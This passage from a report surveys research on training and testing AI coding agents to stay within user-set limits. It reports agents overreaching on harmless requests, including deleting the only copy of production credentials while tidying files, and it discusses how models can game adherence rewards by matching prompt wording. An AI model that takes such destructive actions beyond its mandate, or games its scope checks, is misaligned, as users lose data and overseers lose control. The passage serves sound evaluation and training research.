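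Part of Qwen2.5's gain came before the reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues first trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning, which raised its general score to 34.9 and lowered its IFEval score to 72.3. Reinforcement learning then added 0.4 points to the general score and 11.6 to the IFEval score. The model's score on FollowBench, which also measures instruction following, fell from 55.1 before any of this training to 52.7 at the end.

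The result is encouraging for developers who worry that adherence training makes models less capable. It is weaker evidence about limits that block a shortcut, because none of these constraints made a mathematics problem harder to solve. Training also rewarded correct answers to reasoning questions throughout, and the ablations don't show how much ability the model would have lost without those questions. They remove only the program checks, the graded scores or the gradual build-up of constraints. Ren and colleagues tested no model above eight billion parameters.

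### Limits in the prompt and limits the agent must infer

The measured performance loss from respecting limits also depends on how the test tasks state those limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are trash, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

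Their benchmark covers 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models, with permission prompts switched off. Fixed rules score overreach and task completion separately, based on the log of commands, the agent's tool calls and the files before and after, so a run can count as both a success and a violation. Two people checked 50 runs. The rules caught every violation the reviewers found, but 6 of the 25 flags were wrong, all in one type of scenario.

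Qu and colleagues tested whether a written scope changes behavior by preparing 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the user consents to. GLM-4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, overreached in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. If the block made no difference, the chance of all 13 differences going in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.0002.

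The effect was smaller in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also vary in wording, file layout and number of distractions. The comparison there is no longer paired, because the scenarios that include an explicit scope are different from those that don't.

| Model in Claude Code | 76 pairs, scope stated | 76 pairs, scope removed | 500 scenarios, scope stated | 500 scenarios, nothing said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
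| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | not reported | not reported |

A gap of about three points is within the noise. Qu and colleagues regard the larger gap as an upper bound because they picked the 76 scenarios by hand. Results on this small set were also less stable, and MiniMax's 21.1% became 6.6% with another random seed. This evidence suggests that a written scope can help a great deal on some tasks but does not reliably prevent overreach across many kinds of task.

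The agent product affected overreach more than the wording did. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. The OpenHands overreach figures exclude runs that timed out. This caution didn't appear to reduce task completion, as OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and the other three products completed between 69.9% and 73.5%. However, the completion rate doesn't account for the time users spend answering questions. A developer comparing two training rewards should run both models in the same agent product so that product differences don't affect the comparison.

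*SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) confirms that the product matters most but reverses the ranking. Its search steers runs toward the scenarios that most often cause overreach. Across 10,000 runs, 19.5% overreached, and the choice of product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, against 21% for the model. OpenHands now had the highest rate, at 36.2% on average. The new scoring also counts any net addition or deletion of files as overreach, including changes the user would have accepted. Of the 26 scenarios that triggered overreach almost everywhere, seven explicitly forbade the action, which suggests that a written ban is often not enough. Another six explicitly allowed it, which suggests that the scoring also flags permitted work. These rates were measured under deliberate pressure and don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

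Training prompts should vary in how they convey limits. If every prompt states its limit explicitly, the model can earn the adherence reward by matching the wording, and a test with the same wording will overstate how well the model respects limits that users leave unstated. Stating a limit explicitly also isn't enough to make a model respect it, as Shen's model trained on task reward alone showed.

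A developer could write a full statement of scope for each task, always give it to the grader, and show it to the agent only some of the time. When the agent doesn't see the statement, it must still be able to infer the limit from its surroundings, for example from a note marked "do not delete", or it will be penalized for bad luck. The training mixture also needs matching tasks in which the shortcut is authorized, because an agent that sees only forbidden shortcuts can score perfectly by never taking one. Qu and colleagues built their pairs of tasks for testing, and none of these studies trained on them.

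### What laboratories have disclosed

Companies differ in how much detail they publish about combining these signals. In 2026, Meituan's researchers published RDPO, the full method they used on their LongCat-Flash models. They tested it on instruction following and general quality, where a model can't finish the task by breaking a requester's limit. For limits set by policy, OpenAI published a reward in 2025 that multiplies helpfulness by safety. According to Lu and Jiang, rewards are commonly combined into one score with fixed or changing weights, and they cite a 2025 report on the Kimi models as an example of fixed weights.

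The 2026 disclosures are less detailed on scope. The grading changes that OpenAI lists in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra do not show whether the scope score is added to the task score, used as a gate or imposed as a constraint, how large the penalty is, or how much permitted work the model lost. Saachi Jain's remark about the trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra confirms that OpenAI sees a loss in performance but does not quantify it.

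Companies also use controls outside the reward to keep agents within scope. Qu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 engineering notes on an automatic mode for Claude Code, in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action. An outsider who measures the finished product sees the combined effect of the classifier and the training, and can't attribute a low breach rate or a loss in task success to either one.
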